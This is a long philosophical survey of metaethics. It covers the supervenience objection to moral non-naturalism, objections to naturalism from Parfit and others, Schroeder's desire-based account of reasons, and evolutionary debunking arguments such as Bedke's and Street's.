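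The explanation works if the moral laws are necessary, but it is unclear why they should be. Many philosophers think the laws of physics could have been different, so calling a moral principle a law does not show that it is necessary. McPherson uses the phrase "bruteness revenge" for explanations that remove one unexplained necessity by relying on another. Fogal and Risberg reply that moral laws do not simply repeat the supervenience thesis, because that thesis includes no claim about what explains what. They are right about that, and replacing countless connections with a few laws is an improvement. But each law still links a natural property to a moral one in every possible world, and non-naturalists have not explained why.

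### Grounding

Other non-naturalists appeal to grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) gives the example of Roberto, who is smiling because his face has a certain shape. The shape makes it the case that he is smiling, rather than causing the smile as a joke might. Most philosophers think that if one fact fully grounds another, the first guarantees the second. On that view, if natural facts fully ground every moral fact, exact natural duplicates must be moral duplicates.

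But we can then ask why these natural facts ground those moral facts. With Roberto the answer is easy, because smiling just is having a face of that shape. Non-naturalists cannot give this kind of answer, because they deny that wrongness just is causing needless suffering. McPherson and Plunkett conclude that non-naturalists have only moved "the bump in the carpet", since the connection between natural and moral facts still needs explaining.

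Kit Fine answered that there is more than one kind of grounding. Roberto's smile involves the metaphysical kind, while suffering makes an act wrong through a separate, normative kind. Ralf Bader has also defended a relation of normative grounding, and Enoch later adopted a view of this type. Such a view lets non-naturalists say that suffering makes an act wrong without saying that wrongness consists in suffering. But it doesn't explain why normative grounding should link the same natural features to the same moral ones in every possible world, and Fine denied that the link holds in every world.

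### Hybrid properties and essences

Stephanie Leary tries to avoid the bump by ending her explanation with facts about essence. She thinks it is a mistake to ask for a metaphysical explanation of such facts, just as it is a mistake to ask what caused 2 + 2 to equal 4. Her proposal is that some normative properties are hybrids, with essences that connect them to natural properties on one side and to purely normative ones on the other. Courage might be an example:

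1. It is part of what courage is that anyone who meets a certain natural condition, such as knowingly facing danger to protect others, is courageous.
2. It is also part of what courage is that anyone who is courageous is good to some extent.
3. So anyone who meets the natural condition must be good to some extent.

Leary compares hybrid properties to double-sided tape. On this account, goodness can remain non-natural because its essence does not involve danger or protection. If every instance of a purely normative property comes from some hybrid property in this way, supervenience follows.

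McPherson and Plunkett think this is about as promising a framework as non-naturalists could hope for, but reject the proposal. They see little reason to believe in hybrid properties except that these would solve the problem. They compare the proposal with occasionalism, the theory that God constantly intervenes to keep minds and bodies in step. Someone with no independent reason to believe in such a God would not find this a good explanation of why our bodies move when we decide to move them. The proposal also requires exactly the right hybrids to exist, with enough to account for every instance of goodness and none that made cruelty good.

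Even if facts about essence need no explanation, a philosopher who proposes one needs a reason to believe it. George's dislike of broccoli would need no explanation if hating broccoli were part of his essence, but nobody should believe it is. In ordinary examples, essences connect things of similar kinds. The essence of water involves hydrogen and oxygen, and learning this helps us see how water fits into the physical world. If courage connected natural conditions and goodness that closely, goodness might not be so different from natural properties.

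In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson and colleagues hold that it is part of the essence of moral properties that non-normative facts fully ground their instances, so their account does not need hybrids. They accept that nothing explains this fact about essence, but they regard such facts as legitimate places for explanation to stop, just as we don't normally ask why triangles have three sides.

Ridge describes a possible objection. Suppose it were part of the essence of being morally required that acts are required because they maximise pleasure. A critic could ask why there is no property exactly like being morally required except that acts have it because they treat people as ends in themselves. By contrast, it would be silly to ask why there is no property exactly like triangularity except that it does not require three sides. Bengson and colleagues can answer that the two cases differ only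 because the essence of a triangle is easier to see. That may be so, but then we need some independent way to tell whether a connection comes from a hidden moral essence or is an unexplained connection that has merely been called an essence.

### Whether moral principles explain anything

Enoch's answer also requires moral principles to help explain why particular acts are wrong. Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that they never do. Suppose I break a promise. There are two ways to state the principle that promise-breaking is wrong, at least when nothing outweighs it.

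On the first reading, the principle is that, necessarily, acts that break promises are wrong. This means that breaking a promise and being wrong go together, but not that one explains the other. Everything red and round is necessarily red, for example, but a ball is not red because it is red and round.

On the second, the principle is that acts are wrong because they break promises. If this "because" gives the full explanation, the broken promise is enough to make my act wrong, and the principle adds nothing to the explanation.

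Non-naturalists could use Fine's two kinds of grounding to avoid this dilemma. They could say that the broken promise is the full normative ground of my act's wrongness, while the broken promise and the principle together are its full metaphysical ground. Berker replies that if the two relations are unrelated, it is a mystery why they should fit together in this way. If normative grounding is instead just metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned, the principle has to refer to itself and becomes circular. On Berker's own view, principles summarise explanations that already hold in particular cases.

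Fogal and Risberg object that a summary cannot account for supervenience. Suppose that Matti is good, that his kindness and honesty fully explain why, and that Folke has exactly the same natural properties. An explanation that concerns only Matti does not guarantee that Folke is good too, whereas a general principle would.

Berker could answer that such explanations are general by nature, so whatever makes Matti good would make anyone good. But he would then rely on a claim very like the one that needs explaining. Fogal and Risberg therefore have the better case that something general is involved, although Berker has shown how hard it is to say exactly how a principle contributes to the explanation.

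Fogal and Risberg also think that philosophers have paid too much attention to supervenience and should ask how moral explanations work. That question may well be more important, but answering it does not remove the problem for non-naturalists. Fogal and Risberg intend their account to be neutral between naturalism and non-naturalism, and they assume that the basic moral principles are necessary. A naturalist can explain why the principles are necessary by appealing to what rightness and wrongness are, but a non-naturalist who accepts the assumption still needs an explanation.

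### Normative necessity

Fine suggested in 2002 that non-naturalists should give up the assumption and treat the moral laws as necessary only in a weaker sense, which he called normative necessity. Gideon Rosen developed the idea in *What Is Normative Necessity*. He counts a claim as normatively necessary if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had been. For example, torture would plausibly still have been wrong if everyone had enjoyed watching it, if the Roman Empire had never fallen, or if human beings had evolved from a different species.

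Rosen argues against metaphysical supervenience by combining non-naturalism with Fine's theory that all metaphysically necessary truths come from the essences of things. On this theory, if neither the essence of suffering nor the essence of wrongness connects the two, it is not metaphysically necessary that causing suffering is wrong. Rosen concludes that some possible worlds have the same natural facts as ours but different moral laws, so the supervenience thesis is false.

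Fine and Rosen therefore have no metaphysically necessary connection to explain. But they have to accept that in some possible world the Rwandan genocide happened exactly as it did here and was not wrong. Rosen has suggested that supervenience fails only in extremely remote possible worlds. This would explain why it seems never to fail, because people hold the moral laws fixed when they ask what would have been right if things had gone differently, and so never consider those worlds.

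Alison Hills also doubts that our intuitions about such cases are reliable. She thinks we may be unable to conceive of Hitler as a moral paragon because we find it distasteful to try, whereas we can easily conceive of a well-meant lie as permissible or as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can imagine that it is any of several numbers, without thinking that one plutonium atom could have ten more protons than another. Similarly, we can be unsure whether a lie was wrong and still be certain that an exactly similar lie would have the same moral status.

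Contingent moral laws also bring back the arbitrariness that Sidgwick found unacceptable. If the laws could have permitted genocide while everything else stayed the same, Rosen's robust realist has no further explanation of why they forbid it. Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality*, objects that metaphysically contingent moral truths would leave robust realism with a deeper problem of coincidence. McPherson and Plunkett think the case for supervenience is too strong for Fine and Rosen's answer to be attractive, but suspect that non-naturalists have no tolerable alternative.

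### How expressivists explain it

Expressivists have to explain why people who treat naturally identical acts differently are making a mistake. They don't have to explain a connection between moral and natural properties, because they do not start with two kinds of property. R. M. Hare thought the answer lay in teaching, because a parent who praises one act and condemns another just like it gives a child no pattern to follow. Blackburn thinks that moral attitudes are meant to guide decisions and could not do this if they varied between options with the same natural features. Gibbard thinks the mistake is inconsistency in planning.

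Critics such as Nick Zangwill and Sturgeon reply that these explanations are too weak. Parents and planners benefit from being consistent about situations that might actually arise. It is less clear why they must also be consistent about every possible world, or why inconsistency would show that they misunderstand moral words.

James Dreier raises a further difficulty for quasi-realists, who want to assert both that we ought to judge similar acts alike and that wrongness itself supervenes on natural properties. Explaining the first claim may not explain the second. Ridge suggests that quasi-realists could say that wrongness is a natural property, while holding that judging which property it is involves taking up an attitude. They would then have the naturalist's explanation as well as their own. Expressivists therefore explain supervenience more easily than non-naturalists do, even if they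 have not fully explained why it holds in every possible world.

Error theorists who think only that moral properties happen not to exist still have to explain why moral facts cannot differ unless natural facts do. Their view implies that no two things in the actual world differ morally, but the thesis covers all possible worlds, including those where moral properties exist.

### How much the argument weighs

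Zangwill, a non-naturalist, accepts that the connection between moral and natural properties has no explanation. Shafer-Landau similarly points out that every explanation stops somewhere, since nobody expects physicists to say what makes their most basic laws true. McPherson replies that accepting an unexplained property or law is different from accepting an unexplained link that holds between very different properties in every possible world. Philosophers disagree about whether any other subject requires such links.

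Mathematics is the best candidate for a subject with necessary connections that nothing further explains, since numbers presumably have such connections if they exist outside space and time. But McPherson argues that even if we should accept these connections in mathematics, they could still count against a theory. Mathematics may be successful enough to justify accepting them anyway, whereas ethics has no comparable record of agreement and discovery.

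Enoch accepts that supervenience counts against non-naturalism but denies that it counts heavily. McPherson admits that it is hard to prove him wrong, because there is no agreed way to measure how much such a problem counts against a view. But non-naturalists are not well placed to dismiss the intuition that necessary connections need explaining, because they usually defend their own view by appealing to intuitions, such as the sense that moral and natural facts are just too different to be the same.

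Ridge also points out that many objections to non-naturalism assume that science is the best guide to what exists, which non-naturalists need not accept. This argument relies instead on supervenience, which comes from ordinary moral thought, and non-naturalists themselves treat ordinary moral thought as evidence. The objection is therefore serious, though it doesn't refute non-naturalism. Someone who can't believe any naturalist account of wrongness could reasonably accept an unexplained connection as the lesser problem.

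How serious the objection from supervenience is for non-naturalists depends on how different they think moral and natural properties are. If the two are very different kinds of property, it is very surprising that natural properties should fix moral ones in every possible world. Bengson and colleagues' bolder suggestion that normativity is part of what pain is would make the link between pain and badness much less surprising. But it would also weaken the claim that moral facts are something added to the world that scientists describe, and the objection is strongest against the non-naturalists who most want to keep that claim.

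## Whether a natural fact could tell us what we ought to do

Naturalists can easily explain why moral facts depend on natural ones, because they hold that moral facts are natural facts. Many critics think that claim is mistaken. How much pleasure an act causes, what human beings need to flourish and which rules help them cooperate are all facts about how things are, and it is hard to see how any of them could be a fact about what someone ought to do.

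Derek Parfit held that no psychological or causal fact could be the same as the fact that you ought to do something. He called this the normativity objection. In his example, which Laskowski (2017) discusses in *The sense of incredibility in ethics*, you are in a burning hotel and can save your life only by jumping into a canal. You may know the height of the drop, the depth of the water and what you most want, but the thought that you ought to jump is what settles the question of what to do. T. M. Scanlon agrees with Parfit, and thinks that judgments about reasons bear on what a rational person will do in a way that beliefs about the natural world do not.

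Parfit and Scanlon can accept that the fire is a reason to jump. They deny only that its being a reason is a natural fact.

### Rivers, sonnets and yellow roses

Parfit knew that naturalists would appeal to discovered identities, such as the identity of heat with molecular energy. He replied that even these must fit our concepts. In a passage quoted in *The World is Not Enough* (Howard and Laskowski 2021), he allows that heat might have turned out to be a substance, but says that it could not have been a colour or a king, and that rivers could not be sonnets. He thought our concepts also rule out rightness being identical to any natural property, though less obviously.

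David Copp, a naturalist, agrees that rightness could not be a yellow rose, but he sees nothing absurd in his own proposal that rightness is conformity to standards that enable societies to meet their needs. Bedke (2020), in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, finds the same flaw in this appeal to absurdity as in Moore's open question argument: our concepts do not establish that rightness is a natural property, but that does not rule it out. This criticism is correct, since a rose is not the sort of thing that could be a feature of an act, whereas causing needless suffering is.

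Howard and Laskowski find a better argument in Parfit's remarks. On the simplest causal theories, the meaning of "right" is just the property it refers to, and only investigation can reveal which property that is. If so, we would need to investigate to find out that rightness is not a yellow rose, just as someone who hears the name "Bill" for the first time cannot rule out that it belongs to a rose. But we know that rightness is not a rose without investigating it. Naturalists should therefore accept that moral words carry some descriptive content, for example that rightness belongs to kinds of action.

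Howard and Laskowski think this creates a further problem. If the utilitarian principle is true, anyone who understands it can see that its truth doesn't depend on today being Monday or on our being in Chicago. They argue that basic moral principles are true however the world happens to be, as "seven is prime" is, and that naturalists cannot easily accept this. Bedke answers that such principles could still be about natural properties. Nothing that happens in the world makes it true that water is whatever shares the underlying nature of the liquid in our lakes, yet water can still be H2O. Howard and Laskowski go beyond Moore by challenging theories designed to escape his argument, but their own argument mainly counts against one simple theory of what moral words mean, which naturalists can give up.

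### Too different to be the same

David Enoch's version of the objection concerns the facts themselves, not our concepts. Francén and Moberger (2023) set it out in *The limits of the just-too-different argument*:

1. Normative facts are just too different from natural facts.
2. If they are just too different from natural facts, they are not natural facts.
3. So normative facts are not natural facts.

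"Normative" here refers to the authority that moral requirements seem to have, so the fact that rules of spelling and fashion are natural does not answer the objection. Enoch claims that normative facts are "too different" from natural ones in the sense that they clearly belong to another fundamental category. Mere difference would not be enough, since a toothache and a magnetic field are also very different. He concedes that his intuition about this difference in category is more or less his whole case against naturalist accounts of such authority.

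Francén and Moberger grant that the intuition is evidence but argue that it counts equally against non-natural normative facts. If non-natural facts are those we cannot discover by observation, they include the fact that 7 is prime, and perhaps facts about whether some particles arranged like a chair compose a further object, the chair. We cannot learn how to act from any of these facts. Normative facts seem as different from them as from facts about electric charge, so by the same reasoning normative facts are not non-natural either. If normative facts are neither natural nor non-natural, there are none, and the argument supports error theory.

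A non-naturalist can reply that moral facts are of their own kind, and so differ from facts about numbers as well. This is consistent, but a naturalist can equally reply that moral facts are natural facts of a special kind, and so differ from familiar natural facts. The intuition alone does not favour either reply. Enoch avoids Moore's step from words to properties, but only by assuming from the start that moral and natural properties differ.

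### Whether naturalism makes moral theories trivial

Parfit's triviality objection starts from the fact that moral theories are supposed to tell us something. *Cancelling Schroeder's Implicature* (2015) describes how it applies to a naturalist who explains reasons in terms of desires:

1. Suppose that having a reason to do something is the same as its fulfilling one of your desires.
2. Then the claim "You have a reason to do whatever fulfils your desires" attributes no further property to those acts. It amounts to "Whatever fulfils your desires fulfils your desires."
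3. But the claim about reasons is a substantive one, which many philosophers reject.
4. So having a reason is not the same as fulfilling a desire.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument is probably no stronger than Moore's. Naturalists answer both by saying that a statement identifying reasons with natural facts could be informative in the way that "Water is H2O" is.

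Parfit (2017) considered this answer in *Responses*, replying to Julia Markovits, who had compared her desire-based theory with scientific discoveries about water and heat. He argued that the discovery about heat was informative because it involved two properties. Roughly, to be hot is to have the property that causes certain sensations, melts solids and so on, and physicists found that this property is molecular energy. Having those effects is a different property from molecular energy, just as the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine but is not the same as making the Moon shine. A similar discovery about reasons would be that fulfilling a desire is what makes a fact count in favour of an act. But counting in favour would then be a second property, and the naturalist was supposed to claim that there is only one.

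Parfit's triviality objection goes beyond Moore, because Parfit explains how scientific identities inform us and challenges naturalists to explain how theirs could. They can reply that the second property may also be natural. Heat has a role that consists in its effects, and reasons may have a role in deliberation that we can describe in natural terms, much as Jackson thinks rightness has a role in folk morality. Learning that the fulfilment of desires plays that role would be informative. Parfit would say that this still isn't normative information. But he would then be assuming that no natural property is normative, so his triviality objection would depend on the normativity objection.

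### How anyone could doubt a discovered identity

Hambly, in *The Normative Property Dualism Argument*, presses synthetic naturalists in a similar way, adapting an argument against the identity of pain with a state of the brain. Suppose that being what one ought to do is the same property as maximising happiness, and that this is a discovery. Amina has thought carefully about ethics and doubts it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

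1. Amina's doubt can be rational.
2. To explain how, we must describe a possible world that captures how she takes things to be. For example, someone who doubts that the evening star is the morning star pictures a world where the first body visible in the evening is not the last one visible in the morning.
3. So Amina must think of what she ought to do by way of some feature that could come apart from maximising happiness.
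4. That feature must be normative. If it were natural, a complete natural description of the world would enable her to work out what she ought to do just by understanding the word "ought", which synthetic naturalists deny.
5. So maximising happiness has a further normative property.

If naturalists say that this further property is also identical to a natural one, we can ask how anyone could rationally doubt that identity, and the argument starts again. They are left with either an endless series of normative properties or one that they cannot reduce to a natural one.

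Unlike Moore's argument, this one applies to discovered identities. Its second premise is the most doubtful. Amina's doubt may be rational as long as she cannot rule out the situation she has in mind, even if that situation is not really possible. Hambly admits that the defence of this premise is not conclusive and asks critics for a better explanation of such doubts. Naturalists can look for one in the special nature of moral concepts.

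### Ronnie, Bradley and the dancing

Mark Schroeder thinks naturalists should answer these objections by producing a reduction and showing that it works. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he first explains every normative notion in terms of reasons. For instance, what you ought to do is roughly what you have most reason to do. He then reduces reasons to natural facts.

A friend invites Ronnie and Bradley to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. The obvious explanation is that they want different things. Schroeder proposes that all reasons work this way. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote what that person desires. The fact that there will be dancing explains why going to the party would promote something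 Ronnie desires, but it doesn't explain why going would promote anything Bradley desires.

On this account, Ronnie's reason is the dancing, and his desire is only what makes it a reason for him. He doesn't have to think about his own psychology when deciding to go. Schroeder offers the account as a discovery about reasons, not a definition of the word, so it can be true even if people who understand the word "reason" doubt it.

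The two stages also help to explain why normative and natural facts seem so different. Someone who knows that an act is wrong can work out by reflection that there is a reason not to do it, because normative concepts are connected with each other. But nobody can get from "going would promote something Ronnie desires" to "Ronnie has a reason to go" just by reflecting on the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Schroeder's view that this lack of connection explains why the facts seem different, and Enoch's reply that non-naturalism may explain the seeming difference better. Both theories predict the lack of connection, so it is not much evidence for either.

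### Whether a cruel person has a reason to stop

Bradley loses nothing by having no reason to dance. It is worse if a man who enjoys tormenting cats has no reason to stop because stopping wouldn't help him get anything he wants. The cat's pain, like the dancing, would then be a reason for only some people. Parfit objected that on desire-based theories even our own future agony gives us no reason to want to avoid it.

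Schroeder answers that some reasons may be reasons for everyone, because any desire is enough to support them. In his theory, an act promotes a desire if it makes the desired outcome even slightly more likely than doing nothing would. His best example is reasons for belief. Whatever people want, from new shoes to world peace, true beliefs may help them get it, so evidence can give anyone a reason to believe something. If moral reasons are like this, the cruel man has a reason to stop even if he has no kind desires, because one of his other desires will support it.

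He also separates the weight of a reason from the strength of the desire behind it. In his view, a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it, and he again explains correctness in terms of reasons. A reason based on a trivial desire could therefore outweigh one based on a passion, such as the man's reason to carry on because he enjoys it.

This makes Schroeder's theory much less permissive than it first seems, but it also raises problems. If such slight connections are enough, people have reasons to do absurd things, such as eating a car for the iron in it. Schroeder accepts this, and says that "There is no reason to eat your car" sounds true because we usually mention only reasons that carry some weight. It is also much harder to show that sparing a cat would serve every possible set of desires than to show that having true beliefs would. Even if Schroeder could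 show this about sparing a cat, the cat's pain would give the man a reason to stop only because stopping might help him get something else he wants. Many people will think the pain gives him a reason whether or not it is connected to his desires.

The theory is also an awkward basis for moral realism. If desires help make it true that someone has a reason, facts about reasons are not fully stance-independent. A reason supported by every possible desire would come close to being stance-independent, since it would apply to people whatever they wanted, but a creature with no desires would still have no reason to do anything.

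### Changing what moral words mean

Other naturalists accept that the cruel man may have no reason to stop, and conclude that moral facts need not give everyone a reason to act. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt argued that ordinary moral words are too vague to be worth analysing and proposed replacing them with clearer ones. Roughly, an act would be wrong if it were forbidden by the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society they expected to spend their lives in. People are fully rational, in Brandt's sense, if their desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. His definition of wrongness is naturalistic, but it depends on what such people would support.

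Railton's proposal, that the right act gives equal weight to everyone's interests, avoids that dependence. He admitted that someone whose own interests conflict with morality may have no reason to be moral. He thought the practical solution was to change how we live so that acting morally more often serves people's actual aims.

Philosophers call such proposals reforming definitions. They are meant to keep most of what people use a word for and drop what causes trouble, which here is the idea that morality gives everyone a reason to act. The error theorist Richard Joyce replied in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that this idea is non-negotiable, so nothing without it counts as morality. Suppose someone announced that phlogiston exists after all, because we could use the word for oxygen. We would say that they had changed the subject, since phlogiston was supposed to be released by burning bodies,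 which actually take up oxygen. Joyce thinks that calling something a moral obligation when the cruel man has no reason to fulfil it changes the subject in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two answers. One is to doubt that any concept has commitments it cannot lose. The other is that a reformed morality may be normative enough for practical purposes if most people usually have reason to care about it and society gives them further motives. That is a good case for adopting the reformed concept, but Joyce could accept it and still hold that the obligations people originally believed in do not exist. Reforming definitions find a place for morality in nature only if morality does not have to bind the cruel man. In that case they avoid the normativity objection altogether, because their defenders no longer claim that moral facts have the authority the critics say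 is missing.

### Whether naturalism is close to nihilism

Parfit thought that naturalists who want to keep moral language face a dilemma. If we can state every fact in natural words, moral words add no information and we could do without them. If we can't do without moral words, there must be facts that we cannot state in natural words. He concluded that naturalism is "close to nihilism".

Copp replies in a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (Kirchin, 2017) that a concept can be indispensable even if it refers to something that we can also describe in other terms. Suppose that wrongness is the property of undermining the general welfare. People could still believe that torture undermines the general welfare without believing that it is wrong. Without a concept of wrongness, we could not adopt a policy of avoiding wrongdoing or disagree with the utilitarians who say that wrongness is this property.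 Similarly, people with the concept of H2O but no concept of water could not understand how anyone might believe that there is water in a lake without believing that there is H2O in it.

Copp adds that if wrongness is normative and is the same property as undermining the general welfare, then undermining the general welfare is normative too. He recognises that naturalists must explain how this could be so. His own explanation is that people need to live together and conflict makes this difficult. The ideal moral code is the one that would do most to reduce this problem if people accepted it, and wrong acts are, roughly, those it prohibits. This gives morality a purpose, but someone who benefits from conflict can still ask why they should share it. Copp fairly points out that non-naturalists, who usually think normativity cannot be analysed, also have trouble explaining why no natural property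 could be normative.

Copp distinguishes two senses of the word "fact". If facts are parts of the world, he thinks that the wrongness of torture is a natural fact. If facts are true propositions, he thinks that there are non-natural normative facts, because the proposition that torture is wrong differs from every proposition stated in natural terms. Parfit welcomed this and wrote that it seemed to resolve their main disagreement, since he had never thought that normative truths add anything to the world. The distinction would not so easily resolve Copp's disagreement with Enoch, who thinks that normative truths do add something to the world.

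### Why reduction seems incredible

*Resisting Reductive Realism* (Laskowski 2020) describes how readily people dismiss reductionism. When N. G. Laskowski told the director of a graduate programme about a dissertation defending it, the director replied, "That's crazy." Schroeder, as cited in the paper, explains that people have rarely seen a reduction that could possibly be true. Enoch suggests that the denial of reduction may itself be one of the things we want a theory to preserve. Laskowski takes this as a sign that people find reduction incredible before they reject particular theories. Even defenders of reduction, including Copp and Laskowski, share this feeling.

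In *Just too different* (2020), Copp also tries to explain away the intuition, tracing resistance to naturalism to two ways of thinking about the same property. One way of thinking of an act as wrong includes being motivated to avoid it. We can think of the act as undermining the general welfare without having that motivation. On his account, we then mistake the difference between these thoughts for a difference between two properties.

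Laskowski first tests two simpler explanations. One is that moral thoughts guide action more directly than thoughts in natural terms, but thoughts about oneself do this too, and nobody finds it incredible that "the person typing" is "me". The other is that moral words cannot be defined in natural terms, but "water" cannot be defined in chemical terms either, and chemists don't struggle to believe that water is H2O. The water example also counts against Schroeder's idea that a lack of connections between concepts is enough to explain why moral and natural facts seem different.

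Laskowski proposes that a moral concept combines an idea of a property with a desire. Suppose wrongness is failing to maximise pleasure. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong then thinks it has this property and also wants not to do whatever has it. The phrase "failing to maximise pleasure" doesn't express this desire, so "wrongness" and "failing to maximise pleasure" seem different even though they refer to the same property.

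Schroeder objected that, on theories of this kind, anyone who already has the desire and believes that stealing fails to maximise pleasure would automatically believe that stealing is wrong. But people can believe that it fails to maximise pleasure and still need to work out whether it is wrong. Laskowski answers that the moral concept must contain a different and simpler idea of the same property, perhaps one that people acquire by recognising examples. Someone can then believe that stealing fails to maximise pleasure without noticing that it has the property they think of as wrongness.

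If this is right, reduction would seem incredible even if true, so the feeling that it is incredible is weak evidence against it. Laskowski's proposal could also help answer Hambly's question about rational doubt, because Amina might have two ideas without realising that they are of the same property. But Hambly requires an explanation of how Amina takes the world to be. Her desire cannot provide one, so the simpler idea must, and Laskowski would have to say more about how that idea presents the property to her.

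Bedke thinks opponents of naturalism could still complete Moore's argument if moral concepts revealed the nature of the properties they refer to. The ordinary concept of water doesn't do this. If the concept of wrongness did, anyone who understood it well enough could see, without further investigation, that wrongness is not a natural property. Bedke calls this claim about moral concepts highly controversial. One reason to doubt it is that people who seem to understand wrongness equally well disagree about whether it is a natural property, which would be surprising if the concept revealed what wrongness is.

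## How anyone could know or refer to objective moral facts

Non-naturalists, who hold that no natural fact is a fact about what we ought to do, still have to explain how people find out what they ought to do. We know about fires because their light and heat affect our senses. But non-naturalists usually think that moral facts affect nothing, so on their view these facts play no part in producing our moral beliefs. If many of those beliefs are true anyway, that looks like extraordinary luck.

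### Intuition without a special faculty

Mackie's separate complaint, that knowing moral facts would require a special faculty, was aimed at intuitionism, but intuitionists today rarely claim to have such a faculty. Intuitionism is a view about how we know moral facts, not about what they are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some naturalists would accept it. Hanna (2010), in *Cosmic Coincidence and Intuitive Non-Naturalism*, defines it as the view that an intuition can justify an ethical belief without inference, as long as nothing defeats that justification.

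An intuition in this sense is just how something seems to a person who considers it. Many intuitionists add that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that understanding them properly is enough to justify believing them. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that the duty to keep promises is self-evident, though people may need some maturity to see it. On this view, we learn basic moral truths through understanding and reflection, the same way we learn that nothing can be red and green all over.

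That is a good answer to Mackie, but it does not solve the problem of luck. Understanding a principle may explain why it seems true, but not why that appearance should match a fact that has no influence on us. Even a special faculty of intuition might not be enough. Horn, in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, points out that if many of our moral beliefs came from an unreliable source, such a faculty would only mix some true beliefs in with the false ones, unless we could tell which were which.

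### The coincidence argument

Matt Bedke turned the problem into an argument against intuitionists who are also non-naturalists. In outline, as Hanna presents it, the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that moral facts are not physical.
2. Every physical event has a fully physical cause.
3. Moral intuitions are physical events or states.
4. So moral facts do not cause moral intuitions.
5. If they do not, it would take a cosmic coincidence for our intuitions to match them.
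6. Someone who realises this loses whatever justification the intuitions provided.
7. So if non-naturalism is true, our intuitions do not justify our moral beliefs.

Bedke supports the sixth step with two examples. Andy has the intuition that every person has a non-natural spirit animal, whose species depends on the person's character. Bea has the intuition that invisible, non-natural goblins are fighting a war around her. Andy then learns that his upbringing and psychology fully explain his intuition, and Bea that a brain tumour fully explains hers. These discoveries do not prove that there are no spirit animals or goblins, but Andy and Bea should stop trusting their intuitions.

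Hanna objects that many good beliefs are in the same position. We believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen in the past, and tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing that belief. We can also imagine countless other futures, including one in which the sun bounces along the horizon. Bedke's second and third premises also generalize from cases that scientists have examined to cases that they have not.

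Like Thomson's dark clouds, Hanna's example shows that a belief can be justified even if the fact it concerns did not cause it. But we can explain why our beliefs about sunrises tend to be true. The earth's rotation produced the sunrises from which we learned what to expect, and it will produce tomorrow's too. Andy can't give a similar explanation for his beliefs about spirit animals. The best version of the challenge is therefore to explain why beliefs match the facts, whether or not the facts cause the beliefs. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, also considers this the strongest version, and he thinks non-naturalists can meet it.

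### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Bedke's argument relies on a general claim about physical causes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from one particular influence on our beliefs, natural selection. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Street argues that natural selection largely explains why people almost everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours.

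She argues that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it, and that these tendencies later shaped what people came to judge on reflection. She does not claim that people inherit moral judgments genetically. If the tendencies had been very different, our considered values would have been too. Darwin speculated in 1871 that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

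A moral realist must say how these evolutionary pressures are related to the stance-independent moral truths. Street argues that both possible answers fail.

If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the objective moral facts, our values could match those facts only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. A realist may reply that rational reflection can correct our values. Street answers that we can assess a value only by relying on other values. If evolution distorted most of the values we started with, we would be using distorted values to correct other distorted values.

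Suppose instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped moral truths had more surviving children. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with her adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, moral judgments helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Someone who thinks that favours should be returned will tend to return them, and so receive more help, whether or not the judgment is true.

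Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, since it does not mention moral truths. It is also clearer, because nobody has explained how failing to notice an irreducible moral truth would harm anyone, whereas an animal that fails to notice a predator can be eaten. The account also explains tendencies that many of us reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of our own group. It would be odd to explain that tendency by saying our ancestors had discovered that outsiders matter less.

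Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than all our moral beliefs. If values depend on our attitudes, we should expect the attitudes that evolution gave us to fit them.

She admits that the evolutionary story is speculative. It is most convincing for broad concerns such as survival, family and cooperation. Michael Huemer has suggested that realists could rely on the moral beliefs that do nothing for a person's reproductive success. Horn replies that evolved tendencies often misfire. A taste for sugar and fat kept our ancestors alive when food was scarce but now makes people ill. Similarly, a disposition to be gentle with small children might have evolved when most of the children anyone met were relatives, and would now protect strangers' children as well. So a belief can be useless for reproduction and still come from natural selection. But that is only a possibility, and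 Street's argument needs evidence that natural selection has influenced most of our moral beliefs.

### Natural properties that evolution could have tracked

Naturalists can accept that natural selection shaped our moral judgments but deny that it distorted them. David Copp, for example, holds that moral standards serve a society's need for cooperation. Groups whose members kept promises and punished cheats would probably have cooperated better, which would have benefited their members. If goodness is the natural property of serving cooperation, then selection favoured approval of roughly the things that are good. For Copp's argument to work, our moral beliefs only have to be close enough to the truth for reflection to correct the remaining errors, such as hostility to outsiders.

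Street accepts that people could have evolved to notice natural facts of this kind, as they evolved to notice fires and cliffs. She argues that the difficulty returns when we ask how anyone knows which natural property goodness is. Someone might identify goodness with the success of one's own family instead. Naturalists would reject this by appealing to moral judgments, such as that other families matter too, but evolution has influenced those judgments as well.

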